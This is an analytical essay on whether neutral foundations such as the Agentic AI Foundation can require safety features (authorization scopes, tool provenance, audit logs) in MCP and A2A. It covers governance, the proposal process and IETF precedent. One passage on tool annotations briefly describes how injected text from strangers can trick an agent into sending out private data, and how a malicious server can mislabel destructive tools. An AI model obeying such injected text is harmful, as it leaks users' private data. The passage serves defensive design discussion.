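# Can neutral foundations build mandatory safety features into AI agent protocols?

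## Foundations, protocols and the meaning of a mandatory safety feature

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step, such as searching a database, messaging a customer or deleting a file, and other software carries it out. The agent needs a standard way to communicate with that software, and two open protocols now provide one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand work to another. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry-funded body inside the non-profit Linux Foundation, hosts both. The question is whether such a body can require everyone who builds on its protocols to include safety features (limits on what an agent may do, proof of where its tools come from, a record of its actions), or whether it leaves them optional so that more companies will adopt the protocols.

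The answer matters now because MCP has spread fast. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that by late July 2026 developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year. By November, downloads had passed 700 million in thirty days, up from about 90 million a year earlier (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, *Two Years of MCP Builders*, 2026). Downloads are a poor measure of the number of agents, since an automated build can fetch the same kit many times a day. But use has grown too. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January, though without the underlying counts we can't tell how large that use is. Even on a cautious reading, a single sentence in the MCP specification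 can now affect a large share of deployed agents, if their developers comply with it.

### Who writes the rules

A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that programs exchange, and a specification is the document that defines those rules. An implementer is anyone who builds software that uses the protocol. Many implementers import a software development kit (SDK), a code library that already follows the specification, instead of writing the message handling themselves. A reference SDK is one that the protocol's own project publishes. An SDK's settings therefore affect developers who have never read the specification.

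A shared protocol is useful partly because it reduces the number of integrations developers have to write. David Soria Parra, the Anthropic engineer who first proposed MCP, described to GitHub an "n×m integration problem". If ten AI applications each need a custom connector to a thousand tools, developers have to write ten thousand connectors. With a common protocol, each application and each tool implements the protocol once, for a total of 1,010 implementations.

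Soria Parra pitched the idea to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers, in the summer of 2024, and Anthropic released MCP as open source on 25 November of that year. On 9 December 2025, Anthropic donated the protocol to the newly formed AAIF, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Google launched A2A in April 2025. The Linux Foundation (2025) announced on 23 June that it had set up a project to host A2A, and the protocol moved from there to the AAIF on 17 August 2026 (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026).

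A neutral foundation is a non-profit body that holds a project's name and assets so that no single company controls it. More than 150 organizations, including direct competitors, back A2A, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) argues that such a group stays together only if no participant is in charge. But holding a protocol's name is different from writing its rules. When MCP moved to the AAIF, the project's announcement, Model Context Protocol (2025), promised that the Linux Foundation "will not dictate the technical direction of MCP". The existing maintainers would still decide what goes into the specification, while the AAIF's governing board would handle budgets, membership and the admission of new projects. A safety feature would therefore become mandatory in MCP only if the maintainers wrote it into the specification.

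### Three features and one request

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to delete three files from the company's shared drive. The assistant contains an MCP client, and the drive is accessed through an MCP server that offers a tool for deleting files. The client sends the server a request that names the tool and the three files.

An authorization scope is a named limit on what a credential allows. The client sends an access token, a string of characters issued by the company's login system, which carries one or more scopes. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) uses "files:read" and "files:write" as its examples. If a client with only "files:read" tries to delete a file, the server should refuse and name the missing scope. "files:write" would allow the deletion and, judging by its name, the deletion of every other file on the drive.

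Provenance is verifiable information about who made something and how. For a tool, it covers who published the server software, what source code it came from, and whether anyone altered it on the way. A tool described as deleting files might first copy them to a stranger, and the scope check would miss this because the permission is genuine. An attestation, a signed and machine-checkable statement of provenance, would let the client confirm the publisher before sending anything, but would not show that the publisher writes good code.

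The audit log is a record of who did what and when, kept so that others can check it later. A useful entry for this request would give the employee, the agent, the tool, the three file names, the scope, the time and the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) calls for an auditable chain that runs from the source data through the model's inference and the agent's decision to the action and its effects, with an entry for each handoff between agents. If the assistant deleted the wrong three files, the short entry would identify them, but working out why they were deleted would take something closer to the full chain.

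Scopes limit the damage an agent can do, provenance identifies the tool it uses, and logs leave evidence. All three could work perfectly and the agent could still misread its instructions and delete the wrong files. A confirmation prompt might catch that mistake. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, described this use when he welcomed the July 2026 version of MCP in the project's release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). His example was a query that would delete data.

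### Five strengths of obligation

"Mandatory" can mean several things, and people arguing about safety in protocols often misunderstand each other because some mean a feature that every product contains and others mean one that is always running. The table shows how five strengths of obligation apply to the scope check in the deletion request.

| Strength | What it demands | What happens to the three files |
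|---|---|---|
| Optional | Nothing; the implementer chooses | The server may check for the scope, or may delete files for anyone who can reach it |
| Mandatory to implement | Every conforming product contains the feature, though its operator may leave it off | The server has a scope check, but the files go unchecked if the operator never turned it on |
| On by default | The feature runs unless the operator turns it off | The server checks the scope, except where someone has disabled the check |
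| Mandatory to use | The protocol does not work unless the feature is on | Every conforming server refuses a request that lacks the scope |
| Required for a certification mark | A product must pass a test for the feature before its maker may use the mark | A server without the check can still delete the files, but its maker cannot sell it under the mark |

The rows cannot be ranked from weakest to strongest. A check that is "mandatory to implement" can protect fewer files than one that is on by default, because it may ship switched off and some operators never open the settings. A certification mark is a separate kind of measure. It adds a penalty and an examiner, who can test for any of the requirements in the other rows, but it does not bind a company that does not want the mark. The scheme in the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Launches MCPA Certification to Validate MCP Expertise*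 does not belong in this category, because it tests what people know about MCP and places no duty on any product.

The three features also differ in how easily a protocol can make them mandatory to use. The token travels with the request, so a server can detect a missing scope and refuse the request. A client can likewise refuse an unsigned tool. A log entry is harder to enforce because the server writes it on its own machine, where the client cannot check that it exists. A specification can still require the entry, but to detect a server that skips it, someone has to inspect the server, or the protocol has to make the server return some proof that it kept a record.

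### MUST, SHOULD and the conditional requirement

Specifications state obligations using a small set of capitalized words called normative keywords. Their standard definitions come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's core protocols in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs). *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (RFC 2119; Bradner, 1997) defines MUST as an absolute requirement. SHOULD allows exceptions for valid reasons, once the implementer has understood and weighed the consequences. MAY and OPTIONAL leave the choice to the implementer, so one vendor may include an item because its market requires it while another omits it. The MCP specification adopts these definitions, but applies them only when the words are in capitals (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

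Bradner's definition of OPTIONAL requires a product that includes an option to be prepared to work with one that lacks it, except for what the option itself provides. Read strictly, this means that the lack of an optional safety feature is a poor reason to refuse to work with another product.

Bradner also told authors to use the imperatives sparingly, and only where programs could not otherwise work together or where behavior could cause harm. An implementer who dislikes a new security requirement can cite the first condition, because two programs can exchange a deletion request without a scope. The requirement can still be justified under the second condition, though Bradner's own example of harm, a program that resends data too often and clogs the network, is quite different from an agent deleting a company's files.

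Which of the five strengths applies depends on the verb as well as the keyword. "Servers MUST support audit logging" makes a log mandatory to implement, while "servers MUST record every tool call" makes it mandatory to use. RFC 2119 also contains no means of enforcement. If a company ignores a MUST, its product does not conform, and the consequences depend on whether anyone tests for conformance, notices the failure or cares about it.

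A specification can also contain conditional requirements, which are MUSTs that apply only to implementers who choose an optional part of it. Authorization in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a clear example. It is OPTIONAL, and implementations that support it over HTTP SHOULD follow the specification's authorization rules. Those rules contain dozens of MUSTs, including one that requires servers to confirm that each token was issued for them and not for another service.

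A company whose file server asks for a token but never checks which service the token was meant for breaks one of the MUSTs in MCP's authorization rules. A company whose server deletes files for anyone who knows its address conforms, because it never adopted authorization. Strictly, even the first company could be excused, since the rules as a whole are only a SHOULD. By contrast, under Model Context Protocol (2026), every message MUST follow a standard called JSON-RPC 2.0, with no condition attached. MCP is therefore strict about the message format programs need to understand each other, but lenient about the authorization that could stop them from doing damage once they do.

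There is a good reason for this leniency, since a flat MUST would burden certain servers for little gain. Some MCP servers run as local programs on the user's machine and get their credentials from their local environment, and the specification advises against using the web procedure for them. Others, such as a server that provides public weather data, have nothing to protect. Still, the maintainers could have based the requirement on what a tool can do instead of leaving it to the implementer's choice, for instance by applying it to every remote server that can change or delete data.

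### Two answers

One answer to the larger question is that open bodies dilute safety to gain adopters. Nobody has to use an open protocol, and each compulsory feature gives some implementer a reason to stay away. The best evidence on what makes protocols spread comes from *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), which drew on case studies for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on the IETF's long-range direction. Thaler and Aboba found that protocols succeed early by meeting a real need and by being useful to the first adopters before everyone else has joined. Security did not seem to make a significant difference at that stage. Success also comes most easily, they found, when the people who must do the work are the ones who benefit. Safety features often don't meet this condition. The server's developer writes the scope check, for example, but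 much of the benefit goes to the employee whose files it protects. MCP's designers plainly understood the value of easy implementation. The first design principle in the March 2025 specification (copy at uithub, 2025) is that servers "should be extremely easy to build". Authorization was added only in that version, four months after launch.

The same study offers some support for the rival answer, that open bodies tighten safety once adoption is secure. Many of the protocols that Thaler and Aboba examined began outside the IETF, which helped to improve them only after their success was certain. The web's protocol, HTTP, started with no way to keep a credit card number confidential. The first version of SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, was vulnerable to attackers who posed as the other party, and the second version fixed a number of its technical faults. Thaler and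 Aboba concluded that a protocol can survive its security flaws if its design leaves room to correct them later.

The agent protocols show some of the same movement. The July 2026 version of MCP requires clients that use authorization to check which login server answered them. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a future revision is expected to raise the matching requirement for login servers from SHOULD to MUST. A2A's first stable version, in March 2026, added cryptographic signatures to the descriptions agents publish of themselves. When the AAIF reached 305 members in October 2026, its announcement listed security and governance among the "immediate priorities" (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), though a press release is weak evidence of what maintainers will write into a specification.

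Both answers predict that a protocol will start with loose requirements, so we can't choose between them based on the fact that MCP began without authorization and then made it optional. They differ on what happens once a protocol is widely used. Popularity gives maintainers leverage because it makes the protocol harder for implementers to leave, but it also means that a new MUST would break more software. MCP's maintainers have shown that they can push through a breaking change at scale. The July 2026 version dropped the opening handshake that existing clients and servers relied on. But implementers had been asking for that change, which made busy servers easier to run, whereas a mandatory log would only create extra work for many of them.

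Thaler and Aboba's cases do not settle this either. The protocols in those cases improved after they had succeeded, but an insecure version can stay in use for years alongside a better one that nobody has to adopt. Stronger evidence for the optimistic answer would be an optional protection that an open body later made a default or a condition of use, over the objections of people who had to build it.

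## Who decides in the agent-protocol foundations, and why implementers resist requirements

A small group of maintainers decides what goes into the MCP specification. If an engineer at a bank wants it to say that every MCP server that can delete data MUST keep an audit log, the engineer has to persuade them. The bank may well pay dues to the AAIF, whose Gold members include American Express and JPMorgan Chase (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*), but paying dues will not get the requirement added.

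### What a membership fee buys

Platinum membership costs $350,000 for Linux Foundation members and $370,000 for others, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *Members*. Each Platinum member has a guaranteed seat on the Governing Board. The tier has eight places, all taken by April 2026. TelecomTV's *Linux Foundation announces the formation of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF)* lists the founding eight as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Gold members pay at least $200,000 and share one seat, which Zhong Wu of Shopify took in January 2026. Silver dues start at $5,000 for a small company. Approved universities, non-profits and government bodies join free but have no vote.

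The board works alongside a Technical Committee, in what Techzine calls a two-tier model. Each Platinum member has one representative on the committee, which sets the requirements for new projects to join the foundation and reviews their applications. In principle, this gives the committee some influence over safety, since it could reject a protocol that lacks audit logs. But MCP was in the foundation before the committee existed, so an entry requirement would come too late for it. The Agentic AI Foundation mentioned no safety condition when it announced A2A's arrival.

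The board also set up seven working groups, including "security and privacy" and "observability and traceability". By October there were eight (McDaniel, 2026, *AGNTCon + MCPCon 2026*). These groups write proposals for the board and the Technical Committee. The right places for the bank's engineer to go are MCP's own working groups, because only those can put a change to the specification on the normal path to approval.

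The Linux Foundation keeps one formal power over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under MCP's governance document, any change to the project's decision rules needs approval from LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company through which MCP is organized. This requirement does not cover changes to the text of the specification.

### Eight maintainers

In MCP's hierarchy, Maintainers look after particular parts, such as an SDK, while six Core Maintainers and two Lead Maintainers steer the specification. The Leads can veto any decision by those below them, and they appoint and remove Core Maintainers. Only the Leads can propose amendments to the governance rules, and amendments need approval from two-thirds of the Core Maintainers. Read literally, the veto lets the Leads block a requirement but not write one, though they still have a lot of say over what passes because they choose the Core Maintainers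 and hold what the governance document calls "final authority".

Seats belong to individuals, with no term limit, and no company has a reserved place. Model Context Protocol's original governance proposal explains that this was meant to prevent "capture by any single organization" and to keep corporate interests from outweighing the protocol's integrity. Even so, the two Leads, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, both work at Anthropic. So did Peter Alexander when he became a Core Maintainer, according to Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update*, and Paul Carleton when Nalley wrote in February 2026, which makes four of the eight. Among the others, Caitie McCaffrey works at Microsoft, Nick Cooper at OpenAI, and Clare Liguori at AWS. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced Liguori's appointment in April.

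All three of those companies and Anthropic hold Platinum seats at the AAIF. The maintainers did not get their positions through the membership fee, and there is no sign that their employers tell them how to vote. But a maintainer who spends the working day on a company's MCP products will know in detail how a new requirement would burden that company, and much less about how its absence harms other companies' customers.

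### From idea to specification

Any significant change to MCP must be submitted as a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a design document with a rationale. Anyone may write one. Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced the format in July 2025, borrowing it from the Python and Rust programming languages. The table shows the current procedure for a proposal, as set out in Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*.

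| Stage | Who decides | How the proposal can fail or wait |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | An MCP working group; in exceptional cases the Core Maintainers | After 180 days without a sponsor, the Core Maintainers mark it dormant and close it |
| Formal review | The Core Maintainers, who meet every two weeks | They refuse it, or return it with feedback |
| Completion | The author and the sponsor | It lacks specification text, a reference implementation or a conformance scenario |
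| Release | The Core Maintainers, with three release managers | It misses the freeze and waits for the next version |

Under the Model Context Protocol's rules for working groups, a proposal passes if nobody objects within a set period, which is at least ten days for anything significant. A single member can delay a proposal, but not defeat it, by objecting in writing and either offering an alternative or explaining what would resolve the objection. The group then votes, with a quorum of half its active members, and a failed or contested vote goes to the Core Maintainers. A group's lead has more power and may close a proposal that doesn't fit the project's roadmap, but must explain the decision in writing, and it can be appealed.

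The engineer would have trouble finding the right group. Security topics start at the Security Interest Group, whose Model Context Protocol charter covers both the provenance of server software and "tamper-evident records" of tool calls. The interest group passes mature work to whichever group owns the subject. But interest groups cannot sponsor a SEP, and their conclusions are not binding. If no working group covers audit logs, the interest group has to start one, which requires backing from two Core Maintainers or one Lead.

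Review also depends on the project's roadmap. Under the August 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), proposals in five priority areas should get faster review, while all others should face "a longer queue and a higher bar". Agent identity and security is one of the five areas, with two Core Maintainers assigned to it. Its listed deliverables build on authorization, covering how agents prove who they are and how they pass authority to one another. They don't include audit logs or tool provenance. The roadmap leaves room for further work in the area, so a proposal for either could still fit there, but it would start at a disadvantage.

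The release schedule is another obstacle. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) set a schedule of two versions a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027. Every proposal must be complete about two and a half months before release. An engineer who began in December 2026 would have around six weeks to find a sponsor, build a prototype, win the Core Maintainers' approval and finish the tests, which is hardly realistic. A proposal that missed the deadline would have to wait for the following version, due on 28 September 2027. In the last month before a release, the maintainers accept only critical security fixes and repairs to serious defects, and only by a full vote. A new logging requirement would be unlikely to qualify as either.

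Safety proposals face the same queue as any other proposal, such as one for better file uploads. A protocol that changed whenever anyone asked would be useless to build on, and Model Context Protocol's description of the Core Maintainer role includes a duty of "long-term restraint in protocol evolution". But restraint favors whatever is already in the specification, where most safety provisions are optional.

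### Five proposals that stalled, and one that passed

In late November 2026, the public index of Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposals listed only those with the status Accepted or Final, so it left out the security proposals that the maintainers had refused. An outsider can use it to find accepted security requirements, such as one on how clients install local servers, but has to search closed requests on GitHub for the rest. Anyone who cites the index to show that MCP's maintainers take security seriously is therefore overlooking the proposals they refused.

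The nearest thing to a stalled safety proposal concerns tool annotations, which are labels that a server attaches to its tools. They include four yes-or-no hints, such as whether a tool only reads data or may destroy it. If a user asks an agent to clean up old files, a client can check that the deletion tool is labelled destructive and show the user a list before anything is deleted. The maintainers chose cautious defaults, under which a client should treat an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive. They also made the labels optional, which, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), "kept the barrier to entry low for server authors". Many servers therefore ship without labels, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

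By March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open. GitHub and OpenAI engineers had jointly written one after running into gaps in production. Part of the purpose was to let a client notice a dangerous combination of tools in one session: one that reads private data, one that takes in text from strangers, and one that can send messages out. An attacker who controls the strangers' text can trick the model into sending out the private data. Eight months later, none of the five appeared in the index. The index doesn't show whether the maintainers refused them, they lapsed, or they are still under discussion, though the Security Interest Group's charter lists the GitHub and OpenAI proposal as work it shares with the annotations group.

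The extra work for implementers was only part of the problem. Justin Spahr-Summers, who helped create MCP, had asked of the original labels "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". A malicious server can label its deletion tool as read-only. Jonathan Hefner, another maintainer, could not see how a client would behave differently if it had the labels in one of the newer drafts. These are fair objections, and a MUST would not answer them, because dishonest servers could still mislabel their tools. The post recommends that anyone who needs a guarantee put it in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. That is sensible engineering advice, but it means the proposer has to start again with a different group.

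Users were also split. Developers of autonomous agents treat confirmation prompts as friction and prefer to confine the agent in a sandbox, while companies want more labels than exist now. The developers' preference gives server authors less reason to label their tools. Labelling a harmless tool reduces prompts only in clients that prompt for unlabelled tools, and developers who dislike prompts won't build such clients.

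By contrast, the rule requiring clients to check which login server answered them took effect in the July 2026 version of the specification, four months after its SEP of 25 March. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, presents it as a defense that closes off a whole class of attacks by bringing MCP in line with how existing login standards work in practice. The check only compares two values, so it takes a client developer very little work, and it protects that developer's own users. One success and one stall don't prove much about the process, but they are consistent with the literature on adoption.

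### Why the first adopter waits

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied this problem in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (2006), using economists' models of networks in which a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. A security protocol often gives little protection until the other end of the connection has it too. Their main case was DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's address book so that an attacker cannot forge an entry. Website owners gain little by signing their entries until the programs that look up addresses check signatures, and the operators of those programs gain little by checking until owners sign. Both groups therefore have little reason to go first, even though everyone might be better off with DNSSEC.

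MCP's implementers face the same problem with signed tools. A server author gains nothing by signing tools if clients ignore the signatures, and a client that requires them loses access to most servers. Scope checks are easier to adopt because a company that runs its own clients and servers can turn them on internally and benefit immediately. Either side can keep an audit log without the other's cooperation.

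Ozment and Schechter discussed several ways to get a security feature adopted, including mandates, subsidies and bundling it with something adopters already want. MCP's July 2026 version looks like a case of bundling, whether or not the maintainers thought of it that way. Operators of busy servers wanted the new version, and client developers who adopted it to reach those servers also took on the login check.

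RFC 5218, Thaler and Aboba's study of successful protocols, lists retraining, changes to a business model and interference with an operator's existing tools among the burdens of adopting a protocol, along with the price of hardware. Its example of interference is IPsec, which encrypts internet traffic so that network operators' monitoring software can't read it. Requirements for agents can have similar side effects. For example, an audit log that names the employee and the files creates a store of sensitive data that someone has to secure and eventually delete.

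### A small model of leaving

A few lines of algebra show how much burden a protocol can impose before implementers go elsewhere. The model is an illustration with invented numbers. An implementer chooses between a strict protocol with N users and a lax rival with M. Each user the implementer can reach is worth v. The required safety feature brings the implementer a private benefit s, such as fewer incidents or customers who ask for it, and costs c. The implementer picks the strict protocol if

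vN + s − c > vM,

which rearranges to

c − s < v(N − M).

The left side is the feature's net burden, and the right side is the extra value of the larger network. When the two protocols are the same size, the right side is zero, and the feature survives only if c is less than s, meaning its benefits exceed its burden. Suppose v is 0.01, N is 10,000 and M is 1,000. The right side is then 0.01 × 9,000, or 90, and implementers accept any net burden below that. If the rival grows to 6,000 users, the limit falls to 40. A requirement with a net burden of 60, which implementers would have accepted before, now drives them away.

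The inequality does not include the feature's value to anyone other than the implementer. Even if the audit log saved the bank's customers 500, an implementer facing a burden of 120 would still leave. The bank can change that decision by paying more for servers that keep logs, which raises s.

So far the model supports the optimistic view, because a popular protocol can include more requirements. But it assumes implementers are choosing a protocol for the first time, and by the time a protocol is popular, most already have products in use. If each product costs 5 to change, a new MUST costs the community 5,000 when there are 1,000 products and 50,000 when there are 10,000. The cost to each implementer is still only 5, so the higher total need not make anyone abandon the protocol, but the maintainers hear from all the implementers.

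A harder problem arises if the new version refuses to talk to the old one. Say a fraction f of the 10,000 users has moved, and the net burden of moving, including the cost of changing the product, is b. Another implementer gains by moving only if

vfN − b > v(1 − f)N, or f > ½ + b/(2vN).

With b at 10, f has to exceed 0.55, so nobody gains by upgrading until about 5,500 others have. The first to upgrade loses connections worth nearly 100. The prospect of losing connections, which kept implementers from leaving for a rival, now also keeps them from upgrading.

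Maintainers can soften this by letting products support both versions for a while, so that an implementer who upgrades bears b but loses no connections. Unprotected requests still get through in the meantime, and someone has to set a date on which the old version stops. According to McCaffrey, MCP now requires at least twelve months between a feature's formal deprecation and its removal. If the September 2027 version deprecated an unsafe option, the option could not be removed before September 2028.

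A server that starts requiring scopes shuts out clients that don't send them, and a client that starts requiring signatures shuts out unsigned servers. A server that starts keeping a log shuts out nobody, so on this count a log should be the easiest of the three safety features to require. The difficulty comes from the other terms, since the private benefit s may be small for a server author whose customers never ask to see the log.

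### The choice of forum

In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole analyze how a sponsor that wants users to adopt its technology chooses a standards body to certify it. A strict body's approval is more convincing to users but harder to get, and the body may demand concessions. The sponsor therefore picks the body that is friendliest to it and whose approval will still persuade users. Sponsors with weak ideas need stricter bodies than those whose ideas users already like.

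MCP already had many users when Anthropic donated it to the AAIF, and OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, had adopted it months earlier. By Lerner and Tirole's logic, Anthropic had little need of a strict host, and the foundation it helped to create left the existing maintainers in charge of the specification. A foundation that insisted on mandatory audit logs might not have got the protocol. The theory fits only loosely, because the AAIF does not vouch for a protocol's quality. Anthropic needed to assure competitors that it would not control MCP alone, and handing over the trademark was a concession on that point.

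The theory also implies that sponsors would have to seek out stricter bodies if enough buyers, such as banks and hospitals, refused to connect agents to their systems without proof of security, because users would then be harder to persuade.

### Company seats in A2A

As of March 2026, before the protocol moved into the AAIF, A2A's governance text instead gave one steering committee seat each to eight companies: Google, Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. Each company appointed an employee, whom it could replace at will. Half the members made a quorum, and a decision at a meeting needed a majority of those present. Three votes could therefore adopt a requirement at a meeting of four, but four opponents could block it if all eight members attended. An electronic vote needed five of the eight. The meeting rule also applied to making an experimental extension official.

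Because no company has more than one vote, A2A is better protected than MCP against control by its inventor, but it is more exposed to the companies as a group. A representative who backs an expensive requirement against the employer's wishes can lose the seat the next day, whereas an MCP maintainer keeps the position even after changing jobs. The arrangement was meant to be temporary. The text calls for the committee to settle on a permanent composition, by election or some other method, to take effect eighteen months after the project began unless the committee chooses another time. Eighteen months from the Linux Foundation's announcement in June 2025 is late December 2026.

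### What neutrality prevents

In an interview HackerNoon published when the AAIF launched, Manik Surtani, now the foundation's chief technology officer, based his case for neutral governance partly on ownership. The Linux Foundation holds the trademarks, so a company that falls out with the community can copy the code and develop it separately, but must use a different name. This protection is worth having, and under the model it may also help safety. A breakaway protocol starts without the name and with very few users, which makes N − M large and gives maintainers room to impose a burden. If each vendor ran its own protocol instead, implementers could resist one vendor's requirements by threatening to switch to another's protocol.

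Control of the name does not change what the members want, though. Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic all build both the applications that call tools and the servers that provide them, so each has to implement a new requirement on either side. Eight competitors who would never let one of the others take over a protocol could easily estimate c separately and all conclude that compulsory logs are too much trouble.

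Large members may not want requirements to be easy to implement. Microsoft can easily assign two engineers to build a log for a month, but that much work is a serious burden for someone who publishes a free server at the weekend. A big company might therefore welcome a rule that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. MCP's emphasis on servers that are easy to build suggests that this motive has not prevailed so far, and the maintainers have a reason to resist such rules because they want as many servers as possible.

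Authority in MCP is concentrated in two Lead Maintainers at one company, which makes the protocol vulnerable to capture. That concentration may also make it easier to adopt necessary but unpopular requirements, since the two maintainers could back one that a committee of eight companies would vote down.

As a Gold member, the bank helps choose who fills one seat on a board that handles budgets, not protocol requirements. To vote in an MCP working group, the bank's engineer would have to contribute for three months, win a nomination from an existing member or lead, and wait seven days in case a maintainer or lead objects. A vendor's staff already work on MCP as part of their jobs, but a bank would have to pay someone to do that work.

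## Required to implement or required to use: the IETF record

The IETF has no company seats and no paying members, so the bank's engineer could join one of its mailing lists and start arguing. It also has a much longer record on compulsory security than any agent-protocol foundation. Its engineers have debated since the 1990s whether a protocol should require protection or only offer it.

IETF working groups decide by rough consensus, which Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014) describes as a test of objections rather than a count of supporters. Once satisfied that the group has properly considered each technical objection, the chair may go ahead even if the objectors are still unhappy. At meetings, chairs often ask people to hum for or against an option, which gives a sense of the room without a vote count. The procedure favors the existing draft, because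 changing the text requires consensus and opponents can block a change by showing that there isn't any.

### The Danvers rule

In April 1995 the IETF's steering group asked attendees at a meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, how strong the security in its standards should be. The immediate issue was whether to support "export" grade cryptography, which was deliberately weak so that US companies could sell it abroad. Schiller (2002) recounts in *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols* that the meeting chose by overwhelming consensus to use the best security available, regardless of national policies.

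That decision was about strength, but over the following years the IETF came to read it more broadly, to mean that all its protocols should operate securely. In August 2002, Schiller's document, RFC 3365, made this reading official policy. Strong security became mandatory to implement, but whoever deployed the product could still decide whether to use it.

Schiller argued that products must contain security because it is very hard to predict where a protocol will end up. Protocols that designers repeatedly said would run only on protected networks tended to reach the open internet, and by the time anyone noticed, it was too late to fix them. Schiller also argued that operators should be allowed to switch security off because some networks really are protected, and the extra processing can slow them down considerably.

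The right kind of protection also depends on the application. Schiller gives the example of a system that opens and closes heating vents. Its commands probably don't need to be secret, but without authentication a malicious outsider could change the building's temperature.

Schiller left the choice to the "end user", a term that covered any deployer, including an entire enterprise. Whoever switches off a protection to save processing time may therefore be someone other than the person or organization whose files an agent deletes. Schiller gave no figures on how many operators turned the protections on.

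Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks exposed mass surveillance of internet traffic and led the IETF to go further. RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), recorded a consensus that such surveillance is an attack on privacy, which protocol designers should counter "where possible". The motive makes no difference, because intelligence agencies and criminals use the same techniques and can exploit the same weaknesses in a protocol. Designers must be able to explain how they considered the problem, but the RFC does not require them to encrypt anything.

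RFC 7258, by Farrell and Tschofenig, says that making networks unmanageable would be unacceptable, which gave network operators something to cite in later disputes. It also acknowledges that the IETF does not control whether anyone implements or deploys its specifications. Despite these two large reservations, the document shifted the burden of argument to anyone who wanted to leave traffic readable.

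### IPsec in IPv6

IPsec protects internet traffic beneath the applications, so a single implementation can cover everything a device sends. The designers of IPv6, the successor to the internet's original addressing system, wanted every device to include it. RFC 4294, a 2006 summary of the requirements for IPv6 devices, said that they MUST support IPsec. This matched the Danvers rule exactly, since devices had to include the feature but operators could leave it off.

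Two devices can use IPsec only if they share keys, and agreeing on keys automatically requires a second protocol, IKE. RFC 4294 only recommended automatic key management, partly because the working group had doubts about imposing IKE on small devices. A product could therefore meet the IPsec requirement and still leave administrators to enter keys by hand, which is impractical on a large network.

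When the working group reconsidered the rule in 2010, those who wanted to relax it pointed to this gap and to the range of devices that now used IPv6, from sensors to music players. Many applications were already suitably protected by other tools, such as SSH. Supporters of the change also argued that the MUST had failed, because some vendors had never implemented IPsec.

Opponents saw no reason to weaken the requirement for everyone because of small devices, and proposed keeping the MUST but exempting hardware that couldn't meet it. Others replied that SHOULD already allows for such cases. But one engineer, who had at first accepted a SHOULD for key management, demanded a MUST for both parts after seeing people treat SHOULD as MAY. This is a weakness of SHOULD, because nobody is responsible for checking an implementer's reasons for not complying.

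*IPv6 Node Requirements* (RFC 6434; Jankiewicz, 2011) changed IPsec from an absolute requirement (MUST) to a recommendation (SHOULD) for all IPv6 devices, on the grounds that no single security technology suits every need and that some hardware is too constrained for the full design. Devices that do include IPsec still have to follow a list of MUSTs.

The effect of the 2011 change of wording on products is hard to establish. In a mailing-list exchange in October 2015, Beckman wrote that the vast majority of IPv6-capable devices on the internet had IPsec and that performance was no longer an issue. If that is right, IPsec became common anyway, and the change did little harm. But Beckman cited no survey, and devices that have IPsec don't necessarily use it.

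The IETF has since given the list of requirements more authority without making IPsec mandatory again. *IPv6 Node Requirements* (Chown, 2019) changed the list from an informational document to a Best Current Practice, the IETF's label for agreed guidance. The latest draft revision (Chown, 2026) keeps IPsec at SHOULD.

### Encryption in HTTP/2

When this dispute began, the web used HTTP/1.1, which let each site decide whether to encrypt its pages with Transport Layer Security (TLS). TLS also lets the browser check the site's identity using a certificate. Addresses beginning with "https" use TLS.

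The successor, HTTP/2, grew out of SPDY, an experimental protocol by Mike Belshe and Roberto Peon whose implementations always used TLS. Nottingham, who chaired the HTTP working group, explains in *Strengthening HTTP* (2014) that Belshe and Peon had a practical reason and an idealistic one for using it. The practical reason was that equipment between the browser and the site can interfere with a new version of HTTP that it doesn't recognize, and encryption hides the new version from it. The idealistic reason was that Belshe wanted the faster protocol to be a reward for sites that encrypted.

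The working group adopted SPDY's design but did not make security mandatory to use. *HTTP & Encryption*, slides from the IETF's Berlin meeting in summer 2013, notes that SPDY had introduced that requirement, "but we declined". Hours before the group met in Berlin, its members learned of XKEYSCORE, a surveillance system for searching internet traffic on a huge scale. They held an extra session and found strong consensus for more encryption on the web, but not for any particular way to achieve it.

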